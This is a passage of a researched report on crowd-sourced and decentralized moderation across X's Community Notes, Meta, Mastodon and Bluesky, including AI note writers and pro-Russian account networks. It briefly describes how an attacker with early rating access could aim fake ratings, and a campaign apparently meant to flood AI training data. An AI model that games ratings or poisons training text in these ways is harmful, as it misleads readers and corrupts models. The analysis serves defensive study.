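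Most notes fail because too few people rate them. In October 2026, 88% of all notes had the status "needs more ratings", a share that had barely changed in three years, according to *Briefing* (2026), which DiResta wrote with two journalists for Indicator's newsletter. Engineers on X's Community Notes team found that 54% of the undecided notes from June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for success (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

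Volunteers also lose interest quickly. Laprevotte found 178,783 undecided notes that would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established contributors after the first day. His proposed publication rule would have added 35,945 notes, but the notes that X also approved would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

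### What a visible note does to a post

To measure the effect of a note on X, researchers have to estimate how far the post would have spread without it. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tracked engagement over time on about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note. They compared each post that received a visible note with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of posts without one whose engagement had followed the same path until the note appeared. They estimated that notes reduced subsequent reposts by 46%. Chuai and colleagues (2024) also compared posts with and without visible notes and estimated that notes reduced spread by 62%. They found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Miller and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the program works.

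These percentages cover only what happens after the note appears. According to Laprevotte, notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has already occurred. The effect over the whole life of the post is therefore much smaller:

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of engagement still to come

A 46% reduction in the last 20% of engagement lowers the total by 0.46 × 0.20, or about 9%. This is close to the little under 12% that Slaughter and colleagues estimated for reposts over a post's lifetime. The same note would have prevented about 37% of reposts if it had appeared when 80% of the engagement was still to come.

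The effect on misleading posts as a whole is even smaller, because most of them never get a note. Researchers who used the program's staged rollout on X to look for a change in overall engagement with misinformation found only limited reductions.

The program misses many false posts, but the notes that appear are usually correct. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97% were entirely accurate.

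### Why divisive claims get no note

Some notes fail even with plenty of ratings, because the bridging algorithm requires support from people who usually disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) combined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with separate estimates of users' political positions, and found that the algorithm's viewpoint scale matched the main political division in each of the 13 countries they studied. This eases the Oversight Board's concern that the algorithm might look for agreement across the wrong division, at least in those 13 countries. But a rule that requires agreement across a country's main division will, by design, fail on the claims that divide the country most, which often include false claims about elections.

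A rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 shows how this happens. On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated results feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, and 60 seconds later it added the votes for another group, which included the conservative Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot between the two updates and claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000. He had received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump administration appointee, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

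In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked it, including 13 written entirely by AI bots, but X showed none of the 60. An independent tool that separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones classified nearly all of them as deadlocked, so a shortage of ratings was not the cause. DiResta concludes that a political group determined to believe a falsehood can in effect veto its correction.

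An outside check before the November midterms suggests that the Los Angeles case was not unusual. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, examined X posts that made false claims about the elections and found no note on 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had a note, which implies a sample of about 190. Because the sample was limited to political claims, it is weak evidence of how the program handles scams or miracle cures, where no party has a reason to defend the falsehood.

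### How AI writers get in

X announced in July 2025 that outsiders could build AI programs to write notes, and admitted the first one on 2 September. The AI writers can increase the supply of notes and draft them faster, but human volunteers still rate every note, and the same algorithm decides whether it appears. X labels AI-written notes for raters.

Miller and colleagues describe how a writer earns access. The operator needs an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and does not already belong to a Community Notes contributor. X then tests the writer's 50 most recent practice notes in three ways:

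- At least 95% must link to web pages that load.
- At least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings scores how well each note addresses the claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must beat the weakest fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether the linked page supports the note, so raters have to check that. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

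After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its "hit rate":

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

If 14 of a writer's 100 notes succeed and 4 are rejected, the hit rate is 10% and the writer may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the quota is 500 a day, the maximum. This favors a few successful writers over many average ones. A good record also gives access to more posts. X builds its lists of posts that may need notes from users' requests and from replies, such as those asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list, open to every writer, has about 430 posts a day, and the longest has over 24,000.

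The quota also discourages writers from addressing divisive claims. One version of the hit rate leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings, so notes on obscure posts don't usually lower it. But a deadlocked note with many ratings counts as a failure. An AI writer that had submitted dozens of accurate notes on the Los Angeles rumor would have lost part of its quota.

X delays releasing ratings by 48 hours, but an AI writer with at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the past 90 days can immediately see the ratings on its own notes, grouped by the raters' viewpoint. An attacker who earned this access honestly could later use it to see how many fake ratings a note still needed, and from which viewpoint.

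### How raters judge AI notes

Two 2026 studies of AI writers seem to contradict each other. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer at MIT, ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. R Street instead compared all 31,464 notes that AI writers wrote over seven months with all the notes that humans wrote in that time.

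| | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | AI notes rated not helpful | Human notes rated not helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.07% | 18.02% | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| R Street | 18.0% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The human success rate in Li and Bakker's study is about twice the rate R Street found, probably because AI writers can only write notes on posts that users have already flagged. Those posts tend to attract more raters and to need correcting, so humans also do better than usual when they write about them. Part of the advantage that R Street found for AI therefore comes from the choice of posts.

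Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite problem, because their AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and human notes 51, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings. To correct for this, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. The AI notes also reached helpful status slightly more often, but that difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

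The researchers also modeled 108,169 individual ratings. Raters in the political center rated AI notes about 10 percentage points more favorably than human notes. This advantage shrank toward both ends of the political scale, and faster on the right. In the fitted equation, it disappears at a viewpoint score of about +0.55, and raters further right would prefer the human notes. AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, so they may help least with one of the newer forms of deception.

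In R Street's data, raters most often marked AI notes "not helpful" because they thought the notes weren't needed. This was the reason for 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. For example, one AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only a joke.

X's engineers evaluated their own system, the Community Writer, over four weeks in June 2026. A model first picks posts that are likely to receive a successful note. Two versions of Grok then research each post and draft up to three notes apiece, and other models reject weak drafts. Once a note is up for rating, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, and X showed about 3,600 of those submitted.

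The system wrote 41% of the notes proposed on X that month and 52% of those shown, and it used only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. These are gains in speed and in the use of volunteers' time, though the engineers did not control for cost or for which posts each writer could reach.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as additive, and report that the number of notes X shows per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Figures from September 2026 make it doubtful that output from writers other than X's own AI accounts held steady. If X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. X's own AI accounts wrote 55% of the notes shown in September, or about 102 of the 186, which leaves 84 for all other writers, human and AI. By this rough estimate, the number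 of notes shown from those other writers had fallen by about 16%. R Street found no such decline in the number of notes that humans proposed up to March, so the decline may have started later, or human notes may have become less likely to be shown.

Some users may also have turned from volunteers to AI tools for corrections. Renault, Mosleh and Rand estimate that people on X made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to the AI tools Grok and Perplexity between March and September 2025, according to Indicator.

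### Six accounts, one company

The AI writers' share of visible notes grew quickly. In the fall of 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). By mid-November, a bot named Zesty Walnut Grackle was the program's most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September, as Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator. Indicator believed at the time that power was passing to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

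In October it became clear that X itself ran most of these bots, as its engineers had disclosed in their paper, in published code and in posts on X. DiResta and her co-writers found that six accounts powered by the Community Writer had produced more than 90% of all AI notes in September and the 55% of visible notes mentioned above. X had created Community Notes partly so that it would no longer decide what counted as misinformation, and DiResta argues that it has now reclaimed much of that power.

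The engineers reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as any other AI writer and its accounts face the same entry tests and quotas. DiResta doesn't dispute this, but she points to advantages that equal rules cannot remove. X can use Grok and its own data for free, while an outsider has to pay for both, and few volunteers could afford to generate 240,000 drafts in a month. Quotas apply per account, so an operator with six accounts can have six quotas. About 9% of the Community Writer's notes are rated helpful, counting the ones it deletes. That rate is similar to other leading bots and worse than some of the most prolific human writers, so its success does not seem to come from better writing.

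#### What the raters can still stop

Human raters keep one part of Community Notes distributed, since a note cannot appear on X without their support, and most notes don't get enough of it. Raters also catch factual errors. Columbia Journalism Review found AI-written notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen during his second term, and volunteers voted them down.

But raters can only judge notes that have been proposed. If X instructed its writer to avoid a subject, such as false posts by its owner, raters would have no bad note to reject. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had notes only from AI writers. Some of those posts would have attracted a human note without the AI writers, but nobody knows how many. Outsiders could eventually detect that X's writer was avoiding a subject by examining the public data, if they thought to look. An outage of X's six accounts would be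 easier to spot, because they write more than half of the visible notes.

The six accounts could also all fail in the same way, because Grok models write and screen their drafts. One model can make the same mistake in every note it drafts, whereas hundreds of independent volunteers would make many different ones. DiResta recounts that in the first hours of the Los Angeles rumor, Grok called the zero-vote update anomalous, while noting that the data might be incomplete. It corrected the claim only after accurate reports were available online. Another X tool, which drafts notes for volunteers to edit, produced a note confirming that one update had given Pratt no votes. The screenshot was real, but the tool missed the false conclusion people drew from it. Raters approved neither the faulty note nor the accurate ones.

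A false draft note can also mislead people even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, the news channel MSNBC posted a video of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston, and the bot Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. Only raters could see the draft, and they never approved it, but screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, and some people accused MSNBC of manipulating its coverage. The bot eventually posted a correction.

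### A bot that depends on reporters

DiResta has also built an AI writer for Community Notes, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The bot watches for note requests about US elections and looks for evidence. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it. She hoped the bot could help election officials, who are often too busy to answer rumors quickly. Election rumors suit automation in one respect, because the same stories about dead voters, discarded ballots and suspicious machines return every cycle with new places and names.

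The main difficulty was finding reliable evidence. X requires each note to cite a source, but many state and local government websites block automated access. So do social media platforms, where officials often post their explanations. A person can read an election office's statement on Facebook, but DiResta's bot often cannot and has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the information elsewhere. The bot could read posts on X if she paid for access. On election day the delay may be longer, because officials are busy running the vote and somebody has to find out what happened before any website can report it.

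R Street's data suggest that this dependence is widespread. The sources that AI notes cited most often included Reuters, the BBC, the AP and the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Many AI writers therefore rely on the same few central sources. If one of them published a false report like the one on the Polish agency's wire, AI writers could repeat it in many notes before the source withdrew it. And if no reporter looks into a local rumor, an AI writer may have nothing to cite.

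Blocking bots protects official websites from heavy automated traffic, but it also hides accurate information from programs that could spread it. Election offices could fix part of this problem with little effort by letting approved note writers read their pages. That would not solve the other problem DiResta raises, that an accurate and neutral note can still fail to win over raters from both sides.

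### Meta's notes in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads before the vote. Meta publishes only a page with links to about 40 recent notes, but a data feed behind the page seemed to contain every note shown in the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes between 4 October and 3 November, about 210 a day. Meta told him it shows about 240 a day on average, so he probably captured most of them.

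Mantzarlis used an AI model to sort the notes by subject, and agreed with it on 90% of the sample he checked by hand. About a quarter of the notes (1,669) concerned US politics. Some corrected claims by politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its former professional fact-checkers to flag. But these were relatively few, and many of the political notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. Raters from opposing sides can agree that a note is helpful even if it corrects nothing.

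Eight months after the Oversight Board's opinion, Meta had still not published the fuller data it had promised, and it declined to discuss its plans with Mantzarlis. His data omit notes that volunteers proposed but Meta never showed, which made up 94% of proposals according to Meta's earlier figures. They also omit individual ratings, so outsiders still cannot search for coordinated voting as Indicator did on X.

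## Mastodon: attacks through unattended servers

X can change Community Notes for everybody because it runs the whole system. Nobody can do that to Mastodon, a social network that looks much like the old Twitter, because it runs on thousands of separate servers. A nonprofit of the same name writes the software and gives it away, and anyone can install it, open a public server and set its rules. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) drew on a list of 11,516 such servers with 6.8 million users.

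The servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a shared protocol. Other programs use it too, including Misskey, which is popular in Japan, and people call the whole collection the fediverse. Suppose Anna, on one server, follows Ben, on another. Anna's server subscribes to Ben's posts, and Ben's server sends it a copy of each new one. If a stranger on a third server mentions Anna by name, her server also receives that post and notifies her.

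Each server's administrator, often a volunteer, decides who may open an account and what users may post. Administrators cannot delete an account on someone else's server, but they can block that whole server. Mastodon offers three levels of block. "Reject media" blocks the other server's images and files, "limit" hides its posts from everyone except people who follow the poster, and "suspend" cuts it off completely. Administrators can block servers one at a time or import a ready-made list, according to Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon*, and they can undo a block later.

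### The spam wave of February 2024

In February 2024, a quarrel between Japanese teenagers on the chat service Discord spread to the fediverse. Fyra Labs' *Cyberbullying Gone Global*, a volunteer investigation that warns it may contain mistakes, traces the first wave to a group of trolls, mostly of middle-school age. They wanted to discredit a student group that ran Discord bots, so they sent spam that named one of its members as the culprit.

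One script opened accounts in bulk and another posted from them. TechCrunch reports that participants could launch the bots from inside Discord without setting up their own server. The scripts needed only unattended servers where anyone could open an account, and they exploited no flaw in the software. Smith (2024) argues in *Spammy Saturday* that such servers exist partly because Mastodon is laborious to maintain, which leads hobbyists to put off the work.

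Nine months earlier, spammers had targeted Mastodon's own large servers. Sign-ups there jumped from about three a minute to 900, according to Krebs on Security (2023), and staff temporarily closed registration. In 2024, the attackers chose smaller servers, many of which had nobody on hand to close registration. Well-run servers that had closed their own sign-ups still received spam from accounts created on these smaller servers, because a server accepts posts from any other server that it has not blocked.

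The main wave lasted almost a week. It seems to have reached few people but bothered them a lot. Smith cites an informal poll in which 6% of roughly 1,000 people had received any of the spam, although the poll counted only people who happened to see it. The administrator of Sunny Garden, a server with 517 active users, noticed that a handful of accounts received all the spam (Sunny Garden (2024)).

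Administrators closed sign-ups and blocked the servers that were sending spam. Misskey.io went further and accepted posts only from accounts that its users already followed. The blocks also cut off the real users of the small servers that spammers had taken over.

A software engineer who works on fediverse safety told Discord that the attack was costing administrators "hundreds or thousands of dollars" in infrastructure. Running Sunny Garden cost 105 Canadian dollars that month, of which donations covered 69. Even a few hundred dollars of extra traffic would have used up several months of its donations.

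The attackers also had a chokepoint, because they organized on a single Discord server. The engineer contacted Discord on 17 February but received only form replies. The server was still online when TechCrunch published its report. According to Sunny Garden, the teenagers seem to have eventually agreed a truce or become bored.

### One default setting

On 23 February, the Mastodon nonprofit released an update whose main goal, according to Mastodon (2024), was to reduce bot spam. The update closed registration by default, both on new servers and on existing ones whose administrators had never changed the setting. It also added an hourly check that makes a server require a moderator's approval for each new account if registration is open and nobody with access to moderation reports has been active for a week. On an abandoned server, this blocks new accounts because no moderator is there to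 approve them.

People who abandon a server don't install updates, but many small servers run on commercial Mastodon hosting services, which update all their customers' servers together. Sunny Garden's administrator expected the change to reach many neglected servers this way, though too late to do much about the February spam.

Mastodon's developers in effect used a central power that the network was supposed to lack. They could not log in to abandoned servers, but they could change the default behavior of thousands of servers. Open registration was a weakness the servers shared, and because they ran the same software, one group could fix it. Administrators still have the final decision and can reopen registration or switch off the hourly check.

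Independently owned servers can also fail together because they share software. In the release notes for the same update, Mastodon urges anyone on version 4.2.6 or older to upgrade as soon as possible because of major security problems. An attacker who found such a flaw first could have used it on every server running an affected version.

A Mastodon developer who posts as renchap called the hourly check "highly effective" and urged other fediverse software projects to copy it. The developer was judging the project's own work, and evidence from the next attack only weakly supports this claim.

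### Warning a network that nobody oversees

On 8 October 2024, someone apparently reused the February script. It posted in an endless loop and mentioned ten people in each post, so hundreds of thousands of people received notifications. Some of the spam reached Bluesky through services that copy posts between networks. Most of the spam came from Misskey servers, which Mastodon's new default did not protect. This fits the developer's claim, but Misskey servers had also been a main target in February, before the default changed.

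IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) describes how volunteers responded. IFTAS is a US nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators. In February, administrators had mostly tried to tell one another which servers to block. This time the volunteers counted fewer than 100 servers sending spam and about 30,000 servers and other services that might receive it. If every recipient had to block every sender, the network would need

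30,000 × 100 = 3,000,000

separate blocks. The volunteers contacted the senders instead, which took fewer than 100 warnings. They wrote an alert in English, Japanese and Chinese, and the first administrators closed their sign-ups within an hour. Ten servers were still sending spam after a day, so IFTAS complained to the companies that hosted them. Within 48 hours, the volunteers had stopped almost all of the spam. Six servers never responded, and SW-ISAC's *Abandoned Servers Continuing to Spam Direct Mentions* (2024) named them and advised everyone to block them.

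IFTAS runs a warning center called the Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC). Banks and energy companies have had similar centers for decades so that competitors can warn one another about attacks. Fediverse administrators need such a center more than most because none of them can see the whole network. They also had trouble spreading advice in February because the spammers could read anything they sent to 30,000 servers.

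According to IFTAS's *Social Web Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (SW-ISAC)*, members join by invitation and include server administrators, software developers, security specialists and hosting companies. Each warning is color-coded for how widely recipients may share it, from red (nobody outside the conversation) to clear (anyone). The center covers spam, coordinated inauthentic behavior and disinformation, and it also aims to share the cost of security services that a single server could not afford.

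The center depends on one small organization. IFTAS relies on grants and donations and describes its work as entirely voluntary. It has already closed IFTAS Connect, the online community that organized the October response (IFTAS). It is also replacing its web service for tracking blocks between servers with files that administrators download (IFTAS).

### The Pravda network on Mastodon

In 2025, an operation much less conspicuous than the teenagers' spam appeared on Mastodon. It was probably linked to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that French officials call Portal Kombat. According to VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, these sites publish no original content and mass-produce copies of posts from pro-Russian accounts, Russian news agencies and official websites. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide*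 (2025) links the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea. TigerWeb's own site shared an advertising code with what seem to be the network's earliest news sites.

On 15 September 2025, IFTAS began tracking fake Mastodon accounts that promoted pro-Russian Telegram channels. Some posed as BBC News, Euronews or the independent Russian outlet Meduza. IFTAS's *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) reports 571 accounts by 25 October, over 750 by 21 November, over 1,400 by 16 January 2026 and 2,500 by 17 April. The count grew by about 7 accounts a day between the first two dates and about 12 a day between the last two, though some of the rise may come from better searching. The operators spread the accounts over hundreds of servers, so most administrators would see only a few.

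New accounts post nothing at first, usually for up to a week, and then often use the main language of their server. They still leave traces, such as disposable email addresses, posts that stop mid-sentence and odd profile texts. One account that posted Russian propaganda described its owner as an "Archaeologist who cares about the welfare of amphibians and keeps up with Cooking".

Another sign is that the first account they follow is often Brid.gy, a service that copies a user's Mastodon posts to Bluesky. This gave them a second audience but also exposed them. IFTAS found that matching usernames, schedules and themes were easier to see on Bluesky, where the copies appeared side by side, than on Mastodon's scattered servers, where investigators had no single place to see the whole operation.

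In *Roska Bridge*, an investigation for the Finnish company CheckFirst, Zoé D. (2026) followed hundreds of these bridged accounts. Their posts matched articles on Pravda sites in text, pictures and emoji. On 20 April 2026, a post appeared on Bluesky two minutes after the same text went up on the French Pravda site, and on 23 April another followed the Serbian site by seven minutes. The accounts never linked to Pravda, so readers could not see where the material came from. Zoé D. concludes that the accounts probably belong to the Pravda network but acknowledges there is no formal proof. The close timing shows that software copied the posts, but not who ran it, since anyone can write software that copies a public website.

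Few people on Bluesky seem to have noticed the posts. Two of the accounts published up to 200 posts in a day and still had no followers after two weeks. IFTAS believes the operation is meant to flood the text used to train AI models, in which case followers hardly matter.

#### How the accounts get in and stay in

Zoé D. wrote to the administrators of ten servers that hosted the accounts, and two replied. One said that moderators approved every registration by hand and dealt with reports within hours, though Zoé D. found about ten dormant fake accounts there. The other had worked out how the operators got past manual approval. The operators submit several applications until a moderator approves one convincing profile, then use that account's Mastodon invitations to bring in the rest, which skip the approval queue.

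Douceur described this weakness in vouching in 2002. Administrators could fix it by letting only moderators send invitations, but that would make it harder for real members to bring their friends.

The accounts also ran on Mastodon's original server, mastodon.social, which has over 870,000 users. CheckFirst's *Roska Bridge* lists it among the ten servers where they were still running. The bridge's operators could also have blocked the accounts' posts, because every copied post passed through the bridge. They answered Zoé D. within three hours. They already knew about the Pravda network's accounts and apply some shared blocklists, but they are two people who work on the bridge part time and have no deep expertise in misinformation. They rely on Bluesky to remove the copies, and the original accounts on Mastodon usually keep posting after it does.

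IFTAS stopped reporting individual accounts in January 2026 because doing so took too long. In reply to a reader's question, it estimated that roughly 40% of the known accounts were still online, and that about 5% of servers had blocked the unmanaged servers that the accounts dominated. It said a decentralized system reacts to such an attack "not very well".

That may be a little harsh. If 40% remained, about 60% were gone, and the large platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts in the NATO-accredited center's test. The comparison favors the volunteers, though, because IFTAS had told many of them which accounts to check, while the platforms had to find the fakes themselves.

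IFTAS also seems to make few mistakes. Its *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts* lists 14 known misidentifications among 2,140 accounts, or 0.7%, as of April 2026. But IFTAS relies on administrators to report its errors, and abandoned servers have no active administrators.

In November 2026, the operators began opening accounts on small servers that use the AT Protocol, which Bluesky also uses. These servers store people's accounts and posts, and anyone may run one. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) warns that the operators open only a handful of accounts a day on each server, too few to trigger limits designed for mass sign-ups. It advises administrators to reject disposable email addresses, add a puzzle to the sign-up page, and require an invitation code or close registration if nobody is watching the server. Mastodon's administrators received much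 the same advice in February 2024. IFTAS still tracks the new accounts by hand and has not yet extended its list of abandoned servers to the AT Protocol.

### What blocking does to the network

Most of this evidence comes from single attacks. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) covers blocking on Mastodon from August 2023 to July 2024. It includes 5,413 servers for which there was both a daily record of blocks and a snapshot of which servers' users followed one another. In that record, 932 servers issued blocks and 4,848 received at least one.

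Those two numbers add up to more than 5,413, so several hundred servers must have both issued and received blocks. About 90% of the servers had been blocked by at least one other. Most of them are surely not propaganda outlets, so a block must usually mean something other than proven deception. The large server Hachyderm, for example, considers whether another server endorses hate speech, sends malicious traffic, puts its users at risk or clashes with its ethos.

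Thousands of uncoordinated blocking decisions produced a boundary that lasted even as servers came and went. From one day to the next, 98.6% of pairs of servers kept the same relationship. That figure overstates the stability, because most pairs have no connection and the researchers treated follow links as fixed. But the numbers of blocks that servers issued and received, which were free to change, also followed a steady pattern over the year.

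The researchers measured the blocks and follow links but simulated how information would travel along them. They divided the servers into those that issued blocks and those that mostly received them. In the simulation, information passed easily within a group but crossed to the other group only when enough of a server's neighbors already had it. At the setting that let information spread most easily within groups, it reached 96% of the blocking servers when it started among them, and about 80% of the blocked servers when it started there. As the researchers made crossing harder, information from the blocked servers stopped crossing first.

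A rerun of the simulation replaced every block with an open connection. Information spread further, but the two groups remained partly separate because of who followed whom. Blocks therefore explain only part of the isolation, and some of the rest came from the simulation's rule that made crossing between groups harder. The simulation also ignored the content of the information, so a weather forecast and a forged mobilization order would have spread in the same way. The data end more than a year before IFTAS began tracking the Pravda accounts.

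### Containment and the weakest server

Mastodon's design did limit the damage in one way. The attackers of 2024 and 2025 controlled only the accounts they had opened. At the Polish Press Agency, someone using a stolen password put a false report into every subscriber's feed. An intruder who takes over one Mastodon server can publish only under that server's name, and other administrators can block the server.

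Local knowledge can also help. An administrator who reads every application may notice that an archaeologist who loves amphibians does not belong on a server for French radio fans, and will know if a real member has been wrongly accused. No single owner can end moderation across the whole network, whereas Meta ended its US fact-checking program with one decision.

For the same reason, nobody can remove 2,500 known fake accounts at once. Each administrator has to act, and their time and skill vary widely. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) reports that its 2025 survey found one active moderator for roughly every 3,500 accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before, and that 45% of administrators did at least three major jobs at once. It also reports that automated spam and coordinated disinformation had become the biggest daily drain on administrators.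 In IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), one in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion.

Much of this work is duplicated. Bin Zia and colleagues point out that servers share posts but not what their moderators have learned about them. They trained a small program on each of 50 servers to recognize posts by bots, using 128 labeled posts per server. On their own, the programs averaged 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When similar servers pooled what their programs had learned, without exchanging the labeled posts, the average rose to 0.73. The gain is modest, and the bots in the test openly declared themselves, so they were probably easier to recognize than disguised ones.

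Better tools on well-run servers do little to stop attacks through badly run ones. If 99% of 30,000 servers were secure, attackers would still have 300 to choose from, and in October 2024 they needed fewer than 100. They may need only a disposable email address to open an account on such a server, while large platforms usually ask for a phone code. IFTAS keeps a list of abandoned servers that it recommends blocking. Before listing a server, it reports the spam and waits a week, writes to the administrator on the network and waits another week, and then tries email (IFTAS). A server can therefore send propaganda for more than two weeks before it appears on the list.

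Shared lists save administrators a lot of work, but they bring back some of the risks of a central decision. *Fediverse Blocklists*, a study of the people who make them, identifies three problems with lists in general: they don't include the reasons for their entries, they treat every case as yes or no, and they can grow. Any mistake on a list spreads to every server that imports it. One of IFTAS's lists collects the domains that established fediverse servers already block, and it includes Meta's social network, Threads, because so many of them block it (IFTAS). An administrator who imports that list unedited also cuts off everyone on Threads.

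## Bluesky: one main moderator on an open network

Each Mastodon server handles everything for its own members, from storing posts to moderating them. Bluesky's AT Protocol splits that work into parts and lets anyone run any of them. In practice, one company, Bluesky, runs the biggest version of almost every part, so it can act against a covert network much as a centralized platform does, although outsiders can see more of what it does.

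### The parts and who runs them

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of the network that handle a post. Suppose Anna posts a photo. Her account lives on a personal data server, which checks her password and stores everything she posts or likes. A relay combines new records from all the servers into a single public stream. A program called an App View organizes that stream so an app can show the photo to Anna's followers. Meanwhile, labelers read the stream and attach tags such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts. Depending on the label and the reader's settings, the app hides the photo, puts a warning over it or shows it normally.

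| Part | What it does | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data server | Stores accounts and checks passwords | Thousands of operators, but Bluesky hosts the most accounts |
| Relay | Collects new posts into one stream | Bluesky ran three in August 2025 |
| App View | Organizes posts for apps to display | In January 2026, only Bluesky ran one that covered the whole network |
| Labeler | Tags posts and accounts | Anyone, but only Bluesky's is on for everyone by default |

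Third parties run most of the servers, according to Bluesky's transparency report for 2025 (Bluesky, 2026), but the company said in October 2025 that 99.99% of users relied on its own infrastructure. The relays were also concentrated in August 2025, when Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected data for *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* Bluesky's main relay listed about 25.3 million accounts, while its two newer relays, which it was still testing, listed 20,000 and 35,000 of the same accounts.

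Cost is one reason for this concentration. *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (Lemmer-Webber, 2024) compares the AT Protocol with ActivityPub, which Lemmer-Webber had worked on. Willison (2024), a programmer who summarized the comparison, explains that a Mastodon server imports only the posts that its users follow. Bluesky is designed for participants to keep a copy of the entire network, which already took up more than 5 terabytes in November 2024. Users wrote 61% of all posts in Bluesky's history during 2025, so a full copy must now be much larger.

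The single stream makes coordinated accounts easier to find, as IFTAS noticed when the Pravda network's Mastodon posts appeared side by side on Bluesky. Any researcher can read Bluesky's stream, whereas only the company has such a view of X. But only a server's operator can see who logs in to it and from where.

### What Bluesky has removed

Bluesky began building dedicated defenses against influence operations in 2025 and hired an analyst to investigate them. It removed 3,619 accounts that year for suspected involvement, less than 0.2% of the roughly 2.08 million accounts it removed in total. The company linked most of the 3,619 to foreign state-aligned actors, including some probably in Russia, but gave no separate figure for Russia. It says the true number is probably higher because its ordinary spam enforcement may have caught others.

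In late May 2026, Bluesky's safety team said it had removed another 4,907 accounts since January, at roughly twice the previous year's pace, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). Hong (2026), writing for the Korean site DigitalToday, gives a total of 8,526 for the year from May 2025. That total is exactly the sum of the other two:

3,619 + 4,907 = 8,526

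So either Bluesky made all of its 2025 removals from May onward, or the total covers seventeen months. The claim about pace fits the first reading better. If Bluesky made the 3,619 removals in 2025 over eight months, it averaged about 450 a month. The 4,907 removals in five months average about 980, a little more than twice as many. If the 2025 removals were spread over the whole year, the earlier rate would be about 300 a month and the pace would have tripled.

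If the first reading is right, the figures leave out the first months of 2025, when at least one campaign was active. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) followed a pro-Russian network called Matryoshka on Bluesky in January and February 2025. The network's operators opened accounts in the names of people who were moderately well known on X but had not yet joined Bluesky, such as political candidates and university staff. They used these accounts to promote right-wing German politics before the federal election.

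#### Hours and views

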